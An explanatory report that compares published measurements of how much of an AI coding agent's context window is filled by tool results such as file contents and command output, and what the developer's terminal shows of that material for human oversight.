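# How much of an AI coding agent's context is file contents and command output, and what that means for human oversight

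## How a coding agent fills its context window

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out programming tasks. A developer describes a bug or a feature in a sentence or two, and the agent searches the code, opens files, runs commands, makes edits and runs the tests until it has a result to return. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the agents inside the code editors Cursor and VS Code all work this way. The model only takes in and produces text, and has no direct access to the developer's machine. On each call, it can use only what it learned in training and the text it receives, which is called the context window. The context window has an upper limit, counted in tokens (the units of text a language model processes, each roughly three quarters of an English word). Anthropic's recent models in Claude Code accept up to one million tokens.

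Developers write very little of what fills a coding agent's context window. The agent collects most of the rest itself, as file contents and command output. Published figures for the share of this material range from about 28% to 84%, partly because the share really varies and partly because it is counted in different ways. The material matters to anyone supervising the agent. If an edit is wrong because the agent read the wrong file, the explanation is in text that the developer did not write and may never have seen.

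### The loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* boils the design down to a language model that uses tools in a loop. Around the model sits a second program, the harness, which assembles the context, runs the tools and shows the developer what is happening. In its developer documentation Anthropic walks through a small case, in which the developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts":

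1. The harness sends this request to the model, together with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a request to run `npm test`. The harness runs the command and appends its output, which reports three failures, to the context. This returned text is the tool result.
2. The harness calls the model again with the longer text. The model asks to read `auth.ts` and `auth.test.ts`, and the harness appends the contents of both files.
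3. On the next call the model requests an edit to `auth.ts` and another test run. All three tests pass, and that output goes into the context as well.
4. The model now writes a sentence saying that it fixed the bug, with no tool call attached. The harness takes the absence of a tool call as the signal to stop and hands control back to the developer.

That makes four calls to the model for one line of typing. Anthropic's documentation calls each pass through the loop a turn, but usage varies. In this report, a *step* is one call to the model together with the tool calls it makes, a *turn* is one message from the developer and everything the agent does before handing control back, and a *session* is a series of turns that share one accumulating context.

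The harness has to keep appending because the model retains nothing between calls. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a minimal agent called Ark to show how this works. Its 18-line Python loop gets the next tool request from the model, stops if the request is "finish", and otherwise runs the tool, stores the result and repeats. Before each call to the model, Ark rebuilds the context from what it has stored.

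Codex does the same on a larger scale. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, followed by the model's latest output and the latest tool result. OpenAI wants an exact copy so that its servers can reuse the computation from the earlier call, a technique called prompt caching. Codex therefore avoids editing old text. If the developer switches to another working directory mid-session, Codex appends a message with the new directory and leaves the old one in place. The total amount of text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, although caching keeps the amount of computation closer to proportional.

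For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. Each developer message led to an average of 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls, but the median was only two tool calls, so a minority of long runs pulls the average up. At the median step, the model re-read about 119,000 tokens of accumulated history (roughly the length of a novel), received 875 new tokens and produced 214 (roughly a paragraph).

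### What the window holds

Microsoft's *Understand context in AI agents* lists seven sources from which VS Code assembles each prompt, and the developer's current message is one of them. Other harnesses draw the lines a little differently, but the contents come down to this:

- The system prompt, which is the vendor's standing instructions on how the model should behave and format its replies. It takes 4,200 tokens in the example session of Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a walkthrough of Claude Code with illustrative figures.
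- Tool definitions: the name, purpose and parameters of every tool the model may call. In *Context Usage Breakdown*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one participant found that they took up about 22,100 tokens, in a long chat and a new one alike. Claude Code by default loads only the names of tools from external servers at the start and fetches their full definitions when a task needs them.
- Repository instructions, from files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, in which a team records its conventions and build commands. Notes from earlier sessions and a description of the machine usually come along with them.
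- The developer's messages, including any files the developer attaches.
- The model's own text: its explanations, its reasoning and its tool calls. A request to edit a file contains the new code, so the agent's edits belong here.
- Tool results, meaning file contents, search hits, test output and whatever else the tools return. They vary enormously in size. According to *Token efficiency*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, a single verbose build log can use up a tenth of a window of a few hundred thousand tokens.

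The system prompt, tool definitions and repository instructions are loaded before the developer types anything, and they change little afterwards. The context grows through the other categories, mainly tool results, because the agent chooses what to read as it works. Anthropic describes this as loading context "just in time". The agent keeps file paths and search queries, and loads the contents when it needs them. A developer can attach a file to make sure the agent considers it, but the agent usually finds files on its own.

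Some content is hard to assign to one of these categories. In Anthropic's example session, the developer runs `git status` using a special prefix, and 180 tokens of command and output enter the window as part of the developer's message. When the agent opens a file in a certain folder, the harness automatically adds 380 tokens of rules for that folder, though neither the developer nor the model requested them at that moment. Cursor's display lists the system prompt and tool definitions separately but groups tool results with the rest of the conversation. A reply in the forum thread *Abnormal token count at context usage report/conversation* quotes the official description of the "Conversation" heading, which covers the user's messages, the agent's replies, tool calls, their results and file contents, so a user cannot tell from that heading how much of the context is tool results.

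### One session, several percentages

Even when the categories are settled, the question "what fraction of the context is tool results?" has more than one correct answer. A hypothetical session starts with 15,000 tokens of fixed material and a 200-token request. The agent takes ten steps, each adding 300 tokens of model text and 4,000 tokens of tool results. An eleventh model call then produces the final answer.

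| | Final window (tokens) | Share | All eleven calls (tokens) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed material | 15,000 | 26% | 165,000 | 41% |
| Developer's request | 200 | 0.3% | 2,200 | 0.5% |
| Model's text and tool calls | 3,000 | 5% | 16,500 | 4% |
| Tool results | 40,000 | 69% | 220,000 | 54% |
| Total | 58,200 | | 403,700 | |

At the final call, tool results take up 40,000 tokens, or 69% of the window. This share at a single moment is the *snapshot share*. A researcher who has only a log of the conversation might leave out the fixed material, which would raise the share to 93%. The *cumulative share*, which is tool results' share of all input summed over all eleven calls, is 54%.

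The cumulative share is lower because every call includes all the fixed material, while tool results start at zero and accumulate. The first call contains no tool results, the eleventh contains ten steps' worth, and the average call contains five steps' worth. If all steps are the same size, the cumulative share for a session equals the snapshot share at its midpoint. After five steps, this window holds 36,700 tokens, of which 20,000 are tool results, which gives the same 54%. Let F be the fixed material plus the request, m the model text per step, and r the tool results per step. The snapshot share after n steps is nr / (F + n(m + r)), and replacing n with n/2 gives the cumulative share.

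Session length alone can greatly change the snapshot share. In the same session, the share is 21% after one step and 85% after forty, and it can never exceed r / (m + r), or 93%. Two studies of one agent could therefore report figures as far apart as 21% and 85% if one used short tasks and the other long ones, even if the agent behaved the same way at every step.

The harness also affects what fills the window. To save tokens, Ark sends the model only its four most recent steps plus a short summary of its earlier activity. Under that rule, the final window in the example would shrink to about 32,400 tokens, and tool results would make up 49% of it. Commercial harnesses tend to let the context accumulate, then replace older parts with a summary when the window nears its limit. They can also hand part of the work to a subagent, a second agent with a separate window. In Anthropic's example,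 the subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token summary, so a count of the main window would include the summary but not the files.

Cursor shows its customers both denominators, one in the editor and the other on the billing dashboard. In the forum thread *Massive discrepancy between IDE Context usage and Dashboard Activity logs*, a user who had gone through almost half a month's allowance in one day asked why the two figures differed so much. The reply was that the editor's indicator shows how full the window is for the current prompt, while the dashboard adds up the tokens of every model call, each of which re-sends the conversation. In the fictitious session, the indicator would show 58,200 tokens and the dashboard more than 403,700.

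The invented figures are only roughly realistic. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, steps that enlarged the context added about 1,700 tokens on average in Claude Code and 1,800 in Codex. The invented steps of 4,300 tokens are therefore larger than average, and real agents take many more steps to reach a large context. The 15,000 fixed tokens fall between the 7,850 that load at the start of Anthropic's example and the 22,100 for tool definitions alone in Cursor.

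The cumulative share is useful for measuring how much text a provider has to process. The snapshot at the moment of a particular decision is better for judging what the model could have based that decision on, because the model had only that text.

### In the window, on the screen, read, relied on

These percentages measure what was in the context window, which is easy to confuse with what the harness showed the developer, what the developer read, and what the agent relied on.

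Anthropic's example session gives a token count for each item in the context window and notes what the terminal shows of it. The developer asks for a fix to a login bug. By the end of that first request, the window holds 19,685 tokens, of which file contents, search results and test output account for 8,700, or 44%. The terminal displays 2,245 tokens in full, or 11%: the developer's request, the model's explanation, the closing summary and two diffs, which show line by line what the agent changed. Another 48% of the window gets only one-line mentions. For a 2,400-token source file, for example, the developer sees "Read auth.ts". The remaining 41% does not appear on the screen at all. None of the file contents, search results or test output appears in full. These are a vendor's illustrative numbers for one product in one display mode, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the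 pattern follows from a display that reports the agent's actions and omits most of the results.

What the developer read can differ from what the terminal displayed. People scroll past diffs. They also open files in the editor that the terminal only named, or know a file well enough that its name tells them what the agent saw. According to Zhu and colleagues, the logs that Claude Code and Codex keep by default contain session details, user messages, reasoning, output, tool calls and tool results, none of which records where the developer looked.

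Reliance is the hardest of the four to establish. An agent relied on a piece of context if it would have acted differently without that piece. The piece must be in the window for the agent to rely on it, but a model may ignore some of what is there. Anthropic also reports that models recall material from the window less accurately as it fills up.

*ContextBench* (2026) partly measures the gap. For 1,136 programming tasks from 66 code repositories, experienced developers marked the code needed to solve each one. The researchers then ran agents on the tasks, recorded all the code the agents opened, and required each agent to list the code it considered essential before submitting its solution. The agents left much of the code they had opened off their final lists. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop was 0.18 for GPT-5, 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Devstral 2,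 all 2025 models. The researchers conclude that agents often find the right code and then fail to use it. That may well be so, but the final list is the agent's own account, and an agent could leave out a file that shaped its solution or name one that made no difference. Measuring reliance in the sense defined above would require removing the text and running the agent again.

*Oversight* here means a person's ability to notice when the agent worked from wrong, stale or missing material and to correct it. The word often also covers controls on what the agent may do, such as requiring approval for risky commands or confining the agent to a sandbox. An agent can comply with all of those controls and still produce a bad change because it misread the situation.

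An agent has the wrong material if, for example, it reads the test server's configuration file when the fault is on the live server. Material goes stale when the agent reads a file early in the session and the developer then changes it in the editor. Unless the agent or the harness reads the file again, the model has only the old copy. In both cases the misleading text is in the window, so a developer who saw it might recognise the problem.

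A developer has nothing to recognise when material is missing, as one of the two tasks that Ark failed in Valente's tests shows. Ark had to rename a function throughout a small shop application. It changed the definition and the visible test, and the visible tests passed, but one module still used the old name and crashed a hidden test run. Every line of the diff was fine, but the fault was in a file that the diff did not include. A reviewer could not have told from the diff whether the agent had never opened that file or had read it and overlooked the line.

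Gaps of this kind are probably common. In *ContextBench*, the agents' final contexts covered on average between 59% and 73% of the files that annotators had marked as necessary, depending on the model and the harness. The agents may have opened some of the missing files and failed to declare them. For files an agent never opened, the best safeguard is a developer who knows the code well enough to notice the omission, and that developer needs a display that names the files the agent did open.

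## Benchmark runs: tool results at 63% to 84% of the text

Most published counts of what fills an agent's context come from benchmark runs, because researchers can record those in full and share them. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of one issue and a copy of the code from before the fix, then works alone until it submits a change. The change succeeds if it passes the project's tests. Many studies use a subset, either SWE-bench Lite or SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks that people have checked.

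### Four counts

The highest figure, 84%, comes from *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko et al., 2025). The researchers measured it while preparing an experiment at JetBrains on removing old tool results. They ran SWE-agent, an open-source research harness, with OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-mini three times on each of 50 SWE-bench Lite tasks, for a total of 150 runs. For every step, they counted the tokens in the model's reasoning, its tool call and the tool result, then averaged each count over all the steps of all the runs. Tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in the resulting average step.

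This procedure leaves out the system prompt and the task description, since neither belongs to a step. The 84% is therefore the limit, r / (m + r) in the earlier formula, that the snapshot share approaches as a session grows. The share of an actual window is lower, by an amount that depends on the fixed material. Lindenbauer and colleagues put the context at about 30,000 tokens after 21 steps. If all of that came from the steps, adding 5,000 tokens of system prompt, tool definitions and task text would lower the share to 72%, and adding 15,000 instead would lower it to 56%.

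The lowest of the four counts does include the task. *AttnCompress* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tokens in its runs were 62.6% tool results, 24.8% actions, 8.6% thoughts and 4% task input (the request and the tool descriptions). The runs used Trae-Agent, another open-source harness, with three models (Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Coder-30B) on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

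The other two counts use large collections of recorded runs published by other researchers. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, used 600 runs, 150 for each combination of two harnesses and two open-weight models. Tool results made up 66% to 74% of transcript growth, depending on the combination. Zou, Wang and Hao (2026), in *Compress What You See, Not What You Say*, report that tool results made up an average of 69% of each run in the CoderForge collection. They define a run as including the system prompt and the issue text, so the total used to calculate that percentage probably includes both.

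| Study | Harness and models | Runs | Starting prompt | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindenbauer and colleagues | SWE-agent; GPT-4.1-mini | 50 tasks, three times | Left out | 84% |
| Kumar and Pandey | SWE-agent and OpenHands; Qwen3.5-122B and Minimax-M2.5 | 600 recorded runs | Left out | 66–74% |
| Zou and colleagues | CoderForge collection | Recorded runs | Probably counted | 69% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Trae-Agent; Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 200 tasks | Counted (4%) | 62.6% |

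### Why the counts differ

Two of these studies used SWE-agent and left out the starting prompt, yet their figures are 10 to 18 points apart. A rough calculation shows that the difference comes from the length of the tool results, since the models wrote about the same amount per step in both studies. The JetBrains runs averaged about 1,400 tokens per step (30,000 tokens over 21 steps), of which about 1,200 were tool results and 230 were the model's own text. In the runs that Kumar and Pandey analysed, the average tool result was only about 450 tokens, so a tool-result share of 66% to 74% implies 160 to 230 tokens of model text per step.

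Kumar and Pandey attribute the small results to the design of the tools. A tool that shows one region of a file, runs one test or lists search hits returns a few hundred tokens, whereas a plain shell command might print an entire file. Depending on the combination, the median result was between 118 and 286 tokens, and nine out of ten results stayed below roughly 750 to 1,260. SWE-agent cuts off long results only above 100,000 characters, a limit far too high to affect a typical one.

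Tool design can't be the whole explanation, since SWE-agent appears in both studies. The amount of text returned also varies by model. In *Coherence Collapse* (2026), which compares seven models on SWE-bench Verified, opening a file returned from 448 to 1,682 tokens. The paper attributes this range to the structure of the files. But all seven models worked on the same benchmark, so it seems at least as likely that some models request more of each file than others.

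The 62.6% is hard to reconcile with other numbers in the same paper. In the uncompressed runs of Zeng and colleagues, the agent took about 46 steps per task, and the model wrote about 7,700 tokens in total. The average call sent the model about 24,000 tokens, so if the context grew steadily, the last call sent something like 47,000. Tool results would then be close to 80% of the final context, and the model's own text would be about a sixth, compared with a third for actions and thoughts in the published breakdown. One possible reason for the difference is that the breakdown comes from the paper's first experiment, in which seven of the eight conditions shortened the context in some way. If the average includes those runs, 62.6% is too low for an agent that keeps its full context, and the real gap to the JetBrains figure is small.

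Reasoning can change the share of tool results much more. *SHERLOC* (2026) describes a system that locates the code responsible for a bug and leaves the repair to another agent. With a "thinking" version of Qwen3-235B on SWE-bench Verified, it used an average of 19,500 tokens of reasoning, 9,000 of tool results and 4,500 of input messages. Tool results were just over a quarter of the total, but would be two thirds without the reasoning. Which share applies to the context window depends on whether the harness sends old reasoning back to the model. Kumar and Pandey assume that it does not, so their 66% to 74% excludes reasoning. Lindenbauer and colleagues count reasoning in every step and still get 84%, because their model wrote so little of it.

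The share is lower when measured by number of messages instead of amount of text. In *Blast Radius* (2026), tool results make up 34.2% of the 8,424 messages in 149 SWE-agent runs. Each result answers a tool call that is itself a message, so this share can hardly exceed half, however long the results are.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these counts are smaller or older than the ones professional developers use in late 2026, for which there is less evidence. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined real users' sessions with systems such as Anthropic's Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. It found that tool results consistently took up the largest share of the accumulated context and kept growing as the agent worked. But the largest share can be well under half, and the paper describes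 the sessions only as user interactions, so some may not involve programming. The finding supports the ranking in the older counts but not any particular percentage.

*GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write working logic for video games, reports precise token counts but doesn't break them down by source. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 wrote an average of 74,000 tokens per task and received 280,300 tokens of new input, meaning input the provider had not already cached from earlier calls. The model's own text normally returns as input on the next call, so subtracting it leaves about 206,000 tokens, or 74% of the new input, that the model didn't write. The same subtraction gives 62% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 58% for both Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

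These are loose estimates. The remainder still includes the system prompt, the tool definitions and the task, so tool results alone should come to less. But if the harness drops some of the model's reasoning between calls, the subtraction removes too much and the estimate is too low. These models write between about 800 and 1,900 tokens per step, against roughly 200 in the SWE-agent runs. Part of the difference comes from the task, since building a game feature takes more new code than fixing a bug. They also take in far more, with about 5,300 tokens of new input per step for Opus 5. A developer following such a run has more of the agent's own text to read, and much more of the input that text is based on.

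### File reads, searches and command output

None of these studies cleanly separates the three main kinds of tool result. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) come closest, with a preliminary analysis in *SWE-Pruner*. They ran Mini SWE Agent, a minimal harness that works through shell commands, on SWE-bench Verified, sorted its steps into reading, executing and editing, and added up the tokens of each kind.

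| Kind of step | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Read (open files, search, list directories) | 76.1% | 67.5% |
| Execute (run programs and tests) | 12.1% | 14.0% |
| Edit | 11.8% | 18.5% |

The 76.1% from Wang and colleagues covers all the tokens of a step, including what the model wrote, so it is not a share of tool results and is not directly comparable to the JetBrains 84%. Their "read" category also combines opening a file with searching for a word across the whole repository, so the figure cannot show how much an agent read in full and how much it saw only as search hits.

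Kumar and Pandey report a very different split. Edits make up 30% of the steps but account for 51.8% of tool-result tokens. Reading and executing together account for 43.7%, and most of the rest comes from the steps that end a run. They attribute the edits' large share to the editing tool, which prints the changed part of the file after each edit. Mini SWE Agent edits with `sed`, a shell command that can change a file without printing anything. The same edit can therefore add hundreds of tokens of tool results in one harness and almost none in the other.

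Kumar and Pandey's count may also overstate the share of edits. They grouped steps by tool, and the editing tool commonly used with SWE-agent and OpenHands can also open files, so some of the "edits" may be reads. In *Coherence Collapse*, replacing a piece of text returned between 96 and 457 tokens, and viewing a file returned 448 or more. The average "edit" in Kumar and Pandey's count returned 787 tokens, which looks more like a view.

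Under either split, a large part of the tool results in these runs is the project's own source code. Enormous build logs, which papers on context compression often use as an example, are rare. Kumar and Pandey found results of that size only around the 99th percentile. The large share of source code is fairly good news for oversight, because a developer can open a source file independently of the agent and may already know what is in it, whereas a command's output may exist only in the session.

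However, a developer who sees only the name of the file an agent opened can't tell which lines mattered. Zeng and colleagues give an example from a task on Django, a Python web framework. The agent opened `response.py` to see how the framework builds its replies, and more than 700 lines of the file entered the context. By their reading, the agent needed only one function of about 15 lines.

### How far benchmark runs resemble daily work

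A benchmark run starts from one message describing the issue. The tests used to judge the result already exist, and nobody interrupts the agent. In each of Kumar and Pandey's four combinations, the median run took between 60 and 134 steps after that message. In the developers' sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, each message led to fewer than nine model calls on average. Developers who work this way add more text of their own, and they also get many more chances to notice that the agent has gone wrong.

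The benchmark run then ends, while a developer often stays in the same session and asks for the next thing. *ChainSWE* (2026) partly imitates this by giving agents several linked bugs in a row. Keeping the conversation history from one bug to the next raised the agent's peak context by 10,000 to 16,000 tokens. Old tool results presumably make up a good part of that increase, and some of them concern bugs the agent has already dealt with.

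The fixed material also differs between benchmark runs and developers' own sessions. Task input was 4% of the tokens in the runs of Zeng and colleagues, so little of the text could have been the repository instructions, saved notes and external tool definitions that a working developer's setup may load. One Cursor user in the previous section had 22,100 tokens of tool definitions alone, nearly as many as the average call in those runs contained in total.

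Published collections of runs are also selective. Kumar and Pandey used one that its makers had assembled for training models. It leaves out runs that reached the step limit, runs that the harness stopped early, and runs that produced no change, so it would exclude a run in which an agent kept rereading the same large log until it ran out of steps. Kumar and Pandey acknowledge that the true distribution may contain more very large results than their sample does. SWE-bench Verified is narrow too, since its 500 issues come from only 12 Python projects.

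Of these differences, longer sessions raise the share of tool results, while extra instructions, more messages from the developer and compaction lower it. The benchmark figures are good evidence that an agent working alone on a bug fills most of its context with tool results, but they cannot be applied to a developer's ordinary working day. They also provide almost no evidence about stale material, because only the agent changes the code during a benchmark run.

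## Daily use: GitHub Copilot's traces and developers' own logs

The largest record of everyday use comes from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed a sample from the first week of June 2026, covering 13.5 million sessions by 3.2 million users in the United States, all using the editors Visual Studio and VS Code. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, and they wanted to know how to run the models efficiently, so the paper addresses human oversight only indirectly.

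Only 13% of the model calls came directly after a developer's message, and the agent made the rest while continuing on its own. The median call sent the model 68,000 tokens and got 247 back. The median session had three developer messages and 15 model calls and lasted about four minutes, but a minority of long sessions raised the mean to 41 calls.

Smaller collections show the same imbalance. In the Claude Code and Codex sessions of Zhu and colleagues, steps that followed a tool result outnumbered steps that followed a developer's message by about eight to one. In *CacheWise* (2026), Tiwari, Peter and colleagues found a median ratio of 20 to one among researchers in their lab who used Claude Code.

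Copilot's users also do many things that bug-fixing benchmarks don't include. In a fifth of the turns, the model answered without using any tool, and for 7.6% of users the agent used no tools all week. In the most common type of turn, at 30.5%, the agent explored the code at length with many file reads and searches. Another 9% were retry loops, in which a tool failed and the agent kept trying. The median retry loop took 36 model calls.

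### What the 28% covers

Liu and colleagues divide the input of the average Copilot call into four parts:

- conversation history, 48%
- "function-call messages", 28%
- the system prompt, 14%
- repository instructions and other context, 10%

The 28% is a third of the 84% that Lindenbauer and colleagues measured at JetBrains. Part of that gap comes from different counting methods. The JetBrains count left out the starting prompt. Leaving out the last two Copilot categories, which is roughly equivalent, raises the 28% to 37%. The Copilot figure is also an average over all calls, including the first call of each session, when the agent hasn't read anything yet. In the invented session from the first section, these two methods gave 93% and 54%.

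The bigger problem is that Liu and colleagues do not define their token categories, including "history". Copilot's telemetry, the usage data that the editor sends back to Microsoft, contained token counts but no prompts, file contents, tool arguments or model outputs. History could mean the messages between developer and model, with all tool material counted separately. It could also mean everything from earlier turns, including tool results, in which case the function-call messages would cover only the current turn. A file that the agent had read would then move from function-call messages to history when the developer sent the next message.

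The paper's wording leaves this unclear. It describes the 28% once as function-call messages, which would normally include the model's requests as well as the results, and once as tokens from tool-call results. Another passage attributes the 48% to the model's execution, which suggests that history is mainly the model's own text. But history must also include the developer's messages, since none of the other categories has an obvious place for them.

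The true share of tool results in daily use could therefore be anywhere from somewhat below 28% to just under 76%. It is at the low end if history contains no tool results and the 28% includes the model's requests, so 28% is close to the bottom of the range. It is at the high end if history consists almost entirely of old tool results. If history means earlier turns, and tool results make up 66% to 84% of it, as they did in the benchmark runs that left out the starting prompt, the total is between 60% and 68%. That would make Copilot quite similar to the benchmarks.

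The paper's other totals can't narrow it down because they are inconsistent. The abstract gives 95 trillion tokens for the week, while a table in the text gives 44.9 trillion prompt tokens and 39.3 billion output tokens. That output averages 52 tokens per call over 760.5 million calls. If half of all calls produced at least 247 tokens, the average would be at least about 124, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of calls. Liu and colleagues plan to release a cleaned version of their traces, which would resolve the question if it keeps and explains the four categories.

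### An estimate from TraceLab

Zhu and colleagues had far fewer sessions than Microsoft but much more detail about each. They used logs of 2,676 Claude Code sessions and 1,589 Codex sessions from their own lab's daily work at the University of Washington. The logs came from 43 people, some of whom used both tools. The researchers' software turns each log into a table with one row per step. Before publication, it deletes the text of messages, tool inputs and tool outputs but keeps the number of characters in each.

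Those character counts would show directly how much of the text is tool results. Neither the paper nor the project's website, SyFI TraceLab, gives a total, but the published token tables are enough for an estimate.

For each step, Zhu and colleagues measured how much the context had grown since the previous step and subtracted what the model had written in between. The remainder, text the model had not seen before, came to 430.2 million tokens. Of these, 398.4 million arrived at steps that followed a tool result and 31.8 million at steps that followed a developer's message. The models wrote 186.9 million tokens over the same period. Tool results therefore made up about 65% of everything added to these sessions after the opening prompt, with shares of 55% in Claude Code and 71% in Codex.

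This estimate may be too high, because the text that arrives with a tool result also includes reminders inserted by the harness and anything the developer typed while the agent was working. It may instead be too low if the harness discards the model's reasoning between calls, since the subtraction then removes too much. Codex reports its reasoning separately, and adding all of it back would raise the Codex figure to about 80%. Claude Code does not report reasoning separately, so its figure can't be corrected this way.

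Like the 84% from JetBrains, the estimate leaves out the opening prompt, so the two are roughly comparable. Tool results were about the same size, with steps after a tool result bringing in about 1,100 new tokens in Claude Code and 1,400 in Codex, against 1,200 in the JetBrains runs. But the models wrote more, averaging 690 tokens per step in Claude Code and 415 in Codex, compared with about 230 for the small model at JetBrains. The percentage seems to be lower because a developer's agent in 2026 writes more per step than the benchmark agent did, rather than because it reads less.

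A larger version of the dataset supports the same conclusion. By late July 2026, SyFI TraceLab had 8,058 sessions from 52 users, and the average output per Claude Code step had risen from 690 to 840 tokens. The website doesn't split output by type of step, so the same method gives only a range. For Claude Code, the range is 44% to 54%, compared with 55% earlier. For Codex, whose average output fell slightly, it is 64% to 77%. All the data come from people who mostly build computer systems for research, and Zhu and colleagues warn that other organisations may work differently.

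Shell commands make up 57% of all tool calls in SyFI TraceLab. In Copilot, the most used tool, which opens a file, accounted for 35% of calls, and terminal commands made up 17%. The two sets of figures are hard to compare because a shell command can also print a file. A developer following along can easily interpret a call that opens a named file, but may need some time to work out which files the agent read with a long shell command.

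### Long sessions and old material

In daily use, most of a long session's context comes from earlier tasks. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) covers ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, 42 sessions in all. In sessions of at least 20 model calls, the model re-read an average of 70,000 tokens of earlier context per call in the first tenth of the session and 372,000 in the last tenth. Within a single task, the amount re-read per call grew by a factor of only 1.4.

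The agent used no tools in 46% of the tasks, and in 73% of the tasks that Vartziotis and colleagues classed as questions of understanding. Without tools, the agent can answer only from its training, the developer's words and whatever the context window already contains. If it relies on an outdated copy of a file in the window, the developer can't tell from the current turn, because no file names appear between the question and the answer.

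*The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) covers 857 Claude Code sessions from a single heavy user, of which only 59 were conversations with that user and 567 were subagent sessions. Vartziotis and colleagues found that a main session's log records only the last model call of each subagent, which understates the tokens involved by a factor of ten.

### Text from the harness

Text other than tool results and messages also accumulates in the context. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentSysBench, a set of tools for measuring how agents use computing resources, along with 24 hours of records from a deployed coding agent. The records cover 35,037 sessions, but the breakdown of the context comes from a single session chosen as an example.

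At the first step of that session, system messages made up 99.7% of the input. They contained the agent's role, descriptions of its tools and skills, saved memories, and directives such as reminders of the date. At the last step, step 261, the model processed 166,721 tokens to write 151. By then history made up as much as 84.3% of the input. The resemblance to the JetBrains figure is a coincidence, because history here includes the model's reasoning and tool calls as well as the tool results. The other 15.7% or so, about 26,000 tokens, consisted of system messages and the user's instructions. Chang and colleagues say that users' instructions are typically short, so the harness probably supplied nearly all of the 26,000.

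The harness in this deployment also made its own model calls, for instance to check whether an action was safe or whether the agent was stuck in a loop. Excluding compaction, there were 2,684 of these calls, about one for every 13 sessions, and they took in 6.5 million tokens. That is a tiny amount of text compared with the sessions themselves, but a safety check can determine what the agent is allowed to do next, and it happens outside the conversation the developer is following.

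Other harness text appears in the main window as if the developer had written it. Model providers require each message to have a role, such as "system", "user" or "assistant", and messages that a harness adds mid-session are often labelled "user". *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests from recorded agent sessions, counts these separately from the messages people wrote. Claude Code sessions had an average of 7.8 input messages, 5.8 from people and 2.0 from the harness. In OpenClaw, an agent that also runs on a schedule, people wrote only 3.3 of 10.7, and the rest were reminders, skill instructions and scheduled prompts. Someone who sorts such a log by role will overestimate how much the developer said, and may mistake a vendor's instruction for a colleague's.

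### Five tools and one bug

The effect of labels is easiest to see when the task and the model stay the same. Lars de Ridder, a developer who wrote a program called Context Lens to intercept the requests that coding agents send, kept both the same in *Five CLIs Walk Into a Context Window*. He planted a bug in Express.js, a widely used web framework, and had five command-line tools fix it three times each, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the same prompt.

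| Tool | Tool definitions (characters) | Peak context (tokens) | Largest category | Labelled as tool results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 2,200 | 39,700 | Tool results, 91% | 91% |
| OpenCode | 22,100 | 34,500 | Tool results, 71% | 71% |
| Claude Code | 62,600 | 32,000 | Tool definitions, 55% | 22% |
| Cline | 13,500 | 34,000 | "User text", 75% | No usable figure |
| Aider | 0 | 13,800 | "User text", 96% | None (it has no tools) |

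Cline's 75% is the clearest case of a misleading label. The developer typed one short prompt, as in every other run. Cline puts the contents of files and the output of commands into messages with the user role, along with the time, the list of visible files and the state of the task. Context Lens sorts text by the structure of the request, so it counts all of this as user text. A researcher who applied the same rule to a large set of Cline logs would wrongly conclude that Cline's users write most of the context themselves.

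Aider reaches 96% in a different way. It has no tools for the model to call, so the harness automatically sends a "repo map" summarising the project's files along with the prompt. By a strict definition, Aider's context contains no tool results, but most of it is still material about the code that the developer did not write.

Claude Code's 22% has two causes. Tool definitions took up much of the context, and without them the share would be 49%. Less tool output also entered the window, roughly 7,000 tokens at the peak compared with 24,000 in OpenCode. The bug was small, and because the tool definitions are a fixed size, they would matter less in a longer session. De Ridder's runs are too few to show which tool generally reads more, especially since one decision by the model could change the result. In one pi run, the agent looked through the project's history before fixing the bug, and the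 context peaked at 51,000 tokens, compared with 29,000 in a run where it went straight to the right file.

*Where Context Budget Actually Goes* (Bob, 2026) reports a much higher figure for Claude Code. Bob is an autonomous agent with its own blog, and the post covers 254 of its Claude Code sessions from a single day. Tool output made up 79% of the characters, tool inputs 19% and the agent's own text 1%. This is anecdotal evidence from one unusual setup, and most of the sessions were brief automatic checks. The count also has no category for the system prompt or tool definitions, and it recorded no reasoning.

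Still, the 79% and de Ridder's 22% may describe fairly similar context windows. Tool output made up 26,100 of the 32,800 characters in Bob's average session. In de Ridder's test, Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions came to 78,200 characters. Adding those to Bob's total would lower tool output's share from 79% to 24%.

### Long outputs, cut before the model sees them

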